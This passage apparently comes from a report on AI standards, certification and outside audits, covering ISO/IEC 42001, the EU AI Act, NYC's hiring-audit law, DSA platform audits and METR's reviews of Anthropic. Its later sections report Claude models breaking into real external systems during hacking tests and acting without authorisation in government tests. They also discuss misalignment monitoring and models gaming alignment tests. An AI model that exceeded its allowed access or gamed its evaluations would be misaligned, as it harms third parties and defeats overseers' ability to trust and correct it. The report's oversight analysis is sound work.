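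In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) dismisses the postponement for a different reason. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and that the EU only delayed them instead of changing them. On this view, companies gained less than it seems, because they will still have to meet the same obligations.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

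The year-long dispute centred on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Under it, a company writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on others, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A bank that uses a chatbot can follow the standard as easily as a frontier developer can.

According to the Observatory, American technology companies pushed hard for 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. The editor of 42001 worked for Microsoft and also edited JTC 21's work on the subject. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected that 42001 deals with how a company runs itself, while the Act regulates the products it sells. The Commission eventually ruled 42001 unsuitable, partly because ISO treats risk as risk to an organisation, while the Act is concerned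 with risk to people's health, safety and rights.

Whether a company weighs the risk to itself or the harm to other people can change its decision. If a biased filter for job applications saves a company €2 million a year and the company expects to pay €0.5 million a year in legal claims, the filter is worth keeping when judged only as a risk to the organisation, even if it unfairly rejects thousands of people. The gap between the company's loss and the harm to others is much wider in a catastrophe, because the company can't lose more than it owns. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society, but the company decides what to do about the results.

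Certification firms, not ISO or IEC, issue certificates for ISO and IEC standards. A company hires a firm, which reads its documents, interviews staff and samples records. The firm usually returns every year and repeats the full audit after three years. The company can choose another firm next time, so the incentives resemble those of New York's garages, though national accreditation bodies supervise the certification firms.

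Anthropic obtained an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic learned of this risk from its own tests. The certificate showed that the company had a system for making decisions about AI, but it did not cover what a model could do.

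This makes 42001 useful for checking whether a company keeps records and has someone in charge, but it reveals little about dangerous capabilities. A more demanding standard such as AIUC-1 sets scores for AI agents to reach, though it doesn't cover the underlying models either.

### Income from standards and certificates

Experts give their copyright to CEN and CENELEC, usually without payment, and the associations' national members sell the resulting standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German version of EN 18286 from €149.80. If only ten frontier developers bought a standard at that price, sales would total €1,498.

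Certification can bring in far more, because it involves weeks of work and repeat visits. iTeh Standards' page on the draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, already carries sponsored listings for three certifiers, BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV. BSI is also Britain's national standards body. It votes on European standards and sells certification against many of them. It keeps the two businesses separate, but the group as a whole gains from a standard if many companies seek certification against it.

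Sales of standards depend on copyright, which became harder to defend in March 2024. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed those interests, because the standards are part of EU law.

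ISO and IEC went to court later that year to stop the Commission from releasing standards that contained their texts. They had a lot to lose, because by 2023 about 35% of CEN's standards were direct copies of ISO standards and 81% of CENELEC's were copies of IEC standards.

The ruling has had a narrow effect on AI so far. EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, so a citizen can now ask the Commission for a copy instead of paying DIN. The Commission maintains that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It told the Ombudsman that it would have to refuse requests for preparatory documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, which include selling the finished standard. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) costs €173.40 even as a draft, though DIN normally lets people read drafts free online during the comment period.

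### What the certifiers asked for

Product certifiers wanted the AI Act to require much more outside checking than it does. The TÜV association represents Germany's technical inspection companies, including TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the PIP implant case. After the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the association argued that independent bodies should check all high-risk AI systems before sale. The TIC Council, a global trade association for testing and certification firms, also pushed to give outside assessors a larger role. In 2023 the TÜV association opposed a plan by France, Germany and Italy to let developers of the most capable models regulate themselves. That year the TÜV companies also founded a joint laboratory to develop tests for AI.

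They got only part of what they wanted:

| Kind of AI | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider, if it prefers to do so |
| Biometric systems that don't, or for which no such standards exist | A notified body, or a public authority for some uses by police and border agencies |
| AI for hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
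| AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Whoever the existing product law names, often a notified body |
| General-purpose models | Nobody has to certify them; the Commission supervises their developers |

The Observatory calls self-assessment an important victory for industry lobbyists. The Act's preamble gives another reason for it, saying that certifiers' experience was in product safety and that AI involves different risks. The Commission can later extend outside checks to the other listed uses if it finds that self-assessment works badly and that there are enough capable certifiers.

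Once the high-risk rules apply, the biometric rule will require a company that sells face recognition to hire a notified body until harmonised standards cover the technical requirements. After that, the company can check its own compliance. Certifiers could therefore gain from slow standards in this market, but they lose from them in others, where they need a standard to certify against. They also lost when the EU postponed the rules that would have brought them customers.

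The associations' requests were good for business. If 5,000 systems each needed a €40,000 assessment, compulsory checks would create a market worth €200 million. This commercial interest doesn't make the requests wrong, because a provider that checks its own hiring software has an even stronger interest in the result. But compulsory checks are only half of what the Gujarat trial's results support. The results also support assigning certifiers at random, which certifiers have little reason to want when they earn their living from clients who choose them.

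### American work on frontier models

The United States has gone further than JTC 21 in writing guidance for frontier models, mostly because it began with those models. In 2023 the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models for purposes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It asked developers to predict what a model could do before building it, decide how much risk to tolerate, protect the model from theft and delay its release until they had dealt with the risk. A second draft followed in January 2025.

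The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would no longer be limited by standards imposed in the name of national security. The Center kept its work on biological, chemical and cyber risks, but its new tasks included working on voluntary standards, serving as a single point of contact for industry and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

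| | JTC 21 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Experts, mostly paid by their employers | Government staff, after public comment |
| Main income | Sales by national bodies, and EU grants | Public money |
| Price of a document | About €150 in Germany | Free |
| Main subject | High-risk uses of AI | Capabilities and security of advanced models |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once the Commission approves | None by itself |

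Because taxpayers fund it, the Center can write for six developers as easily as for 60,000 companies. It also tests models itself, so its staff can find out whether a proposed method works. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and judged them easier to hijack and less secure than American models.

The Center has different weaknesses. It depends on voluntary agreements for early access to American models, and a developer that disliked its findings could cooperate less. A government that wants its own companies to win abroad may also be more eager to publish the faults of a Chinese model than those of an American one. The draft federal bill to let the Center license auditors would give it real power over developers, but would also make these pressures matter more.

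AI developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It publishes methods for assessing dangerous capabilities and probably has better access to expertise than any standards committee in Brussels. But its members fund it, and any limit it proposed would apply to them.

### Shared interests and the missing threshold

Standards bodies benefit from rules that many organisations can use, and some of those rules would help prevent catastrophes. A common format for logs would let investigators reconstruct what an AI agent did before an accident. Security standards make it harder to steal a model. The high-risk rules also cover AI that controls power and water supplies, where a failure could kill many people.

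Product certifiers have a reason to go further, because they earn money from measuring things. A TÜV company would gladly sell a test for whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, whereas a firm that certifies management systems doesn't need one. Shared test methods would also let others repeat an evaluator's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Someone still has to decide which results are too dangerous, and neither certifiers nor standards bodies earn more by setting a strict limit.

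Standards bodies are also slow. Even if the EU cuts the average time to develop a standard to four years, developers will release many generations of models before one is finished. A committee can respond by writing standards for processes, which go out of date slowly and already suit its members and its sales. A limit on dangerous capabilities would need frequent revision. A government that wants such a limit will probably have to write it, or pay people with no stake in the result to do so.

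## What outside audits of AI companies and platforms have found

Some AI audits have gone ahead without finished standards. New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023, and large online platforms in the EU published their first compulsory audits in late 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models.

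### Hiring software in New York City

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps decide who gets a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The auditor doesn't have to look at age or disability, or check whether the tool picks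 good workers.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. When an employer posts nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has no automated hiring software, has software that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law.

Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

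Not posting an audit is also cheaper for employers. A posted audit with a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence they could use to sue for discrimination. Fines for not posting start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144*, an auditing vendor's summary of the law (Langley, 2026). Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the fines for a full year could exceed $500,000, but an employer would pay them only if the city found out.

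In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

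The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists, and when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

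This should be less of a problem for frontier AI laws, because thresholds such as $500 million in revenue or 10^26 training operations are much harder to dispute than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. But developers can still have some control over what an audit covers. The California and Illinois laws allow them to write their own safety frameworks, and so to choose which tests they commit to running.

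### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of how it handles illegal content, advertising and "systemic risks", such as harm to children or elections. Much of what the audits cover involves AI, because platforms use algorithms to choose what users see and which posts to remove.

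The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Smaller firms did the other two, with FTI Consulting auditing X and Holistic AI auditing Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press reports that many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms.

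*From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in the firm's magazine *Compact*, reports that 18 of the 19 platforms received a negative opinion. That looks surprisingly harsh given who was paying, but under the European Commission's rules, failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 80 obligations and an independent 97% chance of meeting each one, it would have only about a 9% chance of a clean report. A platform with one faulty complaint form would get the same overall opinion as one with dozens of serious failures.

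The audits show that auditors will report failures by the clients who pay them, at least under some conditions. Many of the obligations were specific enough for an auditor to check, such as the duty to let users report illegal content. The reports were public, so outsiders could have exposed an auditor who overlooked an obvious failure. A negative opinion also had fairly minor consequences for the platform, which mainly had to explain how it would respond. Auditors might be less frank if a bad report could delay a product worth billions.

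*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) criticises auditors for unjustified gaps in what they examined and for their reluctance to interpret the law or assess systemic risks, especially those from recommendation algorithms. Auditors also used the platforms' own definitions of compliance. Holznagel welcomes the publication of these definitions because outsiders can now challenge them.

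KPMG found similar unevenness when it compared reports. Platforms interpreted the duty to assess systemic risk differently, and some didn't say how likely or severe a harm would be. An auditor has little to check in a risk assessment that covers neither.

KPMG also links two overall disclaimers of opinion, in which the auditor declines to reach a conclusion, to investigations by the Commission. Every platform under investigation received at least some disclaimers on individual obligations. An audit firm has an understandable reason not to contradict a regulator during a case, but the public learned least from the audits about the matters that most worried the regulator.

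To guard against lenient audits, the Digital Services Act bars auditors from selling the platform related consulting in the year before or after the audit and from taking a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses its auditor, and the Commission's rules set out how the platform must verify the auditor's skills and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. X replaced its auditor after the first round. The Act would not have prevented X from looking for a softer report, though the change doesn't show that it wanted one.

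The second round of audits covered more services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 21 platforms and two search engines. From July 2025, auditors also had to examine how signatories followed a code of conduct on disinformation. Enforcement also increased, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over misleading account badges. This was the first fine under the Act. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits did not prompt it.

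### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes its own assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Part of its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

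In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but could not check the evidence by inspecting the monitoring system or running new tests.

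The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, that reassurance will no longer hold as they become more capable.

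The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments, but kept all its conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) had been similarly critical of Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report didn't establish this. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

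If 15 people answer a survey and none of them thinks that a model can replace a researcher, up to about 18% of all staff might still think so, at 95% confidence. Even a unanimous survey would only record opinions, and METR's earlier research had found that people judge such questions poorly. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen no other evidence. It agreed because later tests, including its own, had found the model incapable of such work.

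Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers begin. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff gathering records for METR in August noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

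The same episode also counts against outside testers. One evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error connected the models to the internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. Testing for a dangerous ability can therefore cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent, so evaluators need good security as well as good judgement.

### The November assessment and its redactions

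METR had much more access for its next project. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but can't check METR's reasoning.

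In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was true on that estimate, but it was more reassuring than the hidden material.

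The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, though it cited the models it expected to build, not those it already had. METR's review may have influenced this decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

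### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR did the November work under new terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

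| Audit or review | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software, New York City | The employer or the software's seller | Whoever pays | The employer posts a summary |
| Platforms under the DSA | The platform | The platform | The platform must publish, but may remove confidential details |
| METR's October 2026 review | METR, largely from donations | Anthropic | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
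| METR's November 2026 assessment | METR, largely from donations | Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| Accenture's planned evaluations | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled standard yet |

METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies have given it free computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but by METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and because METR is too small and has no authority Anthropic couldn't take back.

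The last point is the most serious, because a developer that allows access voluntarily can end it after a critical report, and METR would then lose the information that makes its reports valuable. An evaluator can therefore depend on its client even if it takes no fee. So far METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic and has received more access, which reflects well on both, but a law guaranteeing access would be a better safeguard than relying on a developer's goodwill.

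Accenture, a large consulting firm, has a more familiar conflict of interest. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars the audit firms it covers from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

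Someone inside a company, but independent of its managers, could also choose the reviewer. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's board and may not directly hold Anthropic shares. The trust may request an outside review of the company's risk report, but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a review would work somewhat like one commissioned by a listed company's independent audit committee.

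OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what Altman promised.

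### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. The level depends on what the auditors examined and how much they had to take on trust. It helps readers distinguish between auditors who conclude that the risk is low after reading one report and those who reach the same conclusion after months inside the company. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since a thorough audit may conclude the opposite.

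| Level | What the auditor can assess | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, over a limited period, with heavy reliance on the company's information | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The relevant systems, procedures and risks in full, with few assumptions left unchecked | No |
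| AAL-4 | All of this continuously, while ruling out significant deception by the company | No |

A developer might claim that its monitoring catches 95% of dangerous actions by its AI agents. At AAL-1, an auditor could check that figure for one system using the company's data. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview staff and look for teams that run agents without monitoring. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be able to detect a computer cluster that the developer had deliberately kept out of its records. PIP hid its industrial silicone from a certifier whose checks would have ranked far below AAL-4.

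METR's October review falls somewhat short of AAL-1 because it relied on a single document from the company. The November assessment comes closer to AAL-2 because METR saw extensive internal data about the company's research as a whole. The scale fits the other audits less well because it is for frontier AI. New York's bias audits cover one narrow property of one tool and would rank below AAL-1. The DSA audits cover a whole company, as AAL-2 requires, but the auditors relied on the platforms' own definitions, which fits a lower level.

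Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. By contrast, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, during which a developer may replace its models several times.

Many of the people behind this proposal would gain from a market for auditing. Its more than 40 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI insurance start-up AIUC. Miles Brundage works for AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. The paper calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, but it also proposes measures that an industry seeking only more business would probably have left out: oversight of auditors, disclosure of their financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers,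 and new ways of paying for audits.

### The case for public auditors

Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to take more control where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the auditor had to see sensitive information. Frontier AI seems to meet all four conditions.

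One proposal is to divide the work by how deeply the auditor has to look into a model. Private firms could run "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only the model's answers, and could audit a developer's security and management under public supervision. Government staff would take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Officials with security clearances could then study how a model might help make a weapon without sharing that knowledge with commercial auditors.

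The comparison shows how governments have divided such work, but not which arrangement prevents the most accidents. Public bodies hire slowly and pay less than AI companies. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. At $250,000 each, 300 people would cost $75 million a year, less than a fifth of the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest. Recruitment is therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Public testers also make mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model behaved in unauthorised ways during the institute's own hacking tests.

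California has chosen a middle course with its frontier AI law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, because they have most of the expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. The hope is that this will produce enough evidence to write better rules later.

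Verification is still weak. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, and the Carnegie report says California needs to strengthen its system of evaluators and make sure serious incidents reach the government. The report also treats how detailed safety frameworks must be as an open question. A vague framework would leave an auditor little to check, which could also weaken Illinois's mandatory audits.

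Since finishing work on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports under the law. These moves don't discredit their work, but they show how small the field is. A state that needs independent verifiers will be choosing from a few hundred people, many of whom have worked for the companies they would check or may want to later.

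### What specialists and accountants can each do

The audits so far suggest that accounting firms and specialist evaluators miss different things. METR knew from its own research why a staff survey was poor evidence about automated research, and it could test a model itself to check whether the conclusion held anyway. An accountant could have noticed the missing survey answer, but probably not that the survey was poor evidence. The accountants who audited the platforms were most comfortable with specific duties and least comfortable with systemic risk, the part of the DSA that most resembles catastrophic AI risk.

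Accountants are better placed to check whether the evidence is complete. Before they test a sample of invoices, they check that the list of invoices is complete. Anthropic's first search for break-ins failed at this step because it left out some tests that had internet access. An accountant who compared a list of all the tests with the list of transcripts could have caught the gap without knowing anything about hacking. Large accounting firms can also send dozens of people to several companies at once, while METR has six people at Anthropic.

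Neither group can yet say how much risk of losing control over AI is too much, or measure that risk reliably. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature given the state of the science. Companies don't make standard, clearly falsifiable claims about this risk, and a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can argue over it and gradually develop standards.

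Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that some evidence has to stay confidential, and that experts must interpret it for everyone else. Both sides can cite METR's November assessment as support. Without METR, the public would not have learned how close the private estimate was to two. But because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, other researchers cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly. Developers could meet part of Cotra's demand by publishing evidence once it is too old to help a rival, though by then it would also be less useful for stopping anything.

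Outside reviewers have corrected errors, exposed weak arguments and prompted one company to find an incident it had missed. Nobody has yet shown that an AI audit prevented a catastrophe, and catastrophes are so rare that their absence would not show it.

Late publication limits even these benefits. METR's review of the risks from automated research came out on November 5, 2026, but covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. If those models had been dangerous, the public warning would have come almost four months late, and METR would have had no power to withdraw the models.
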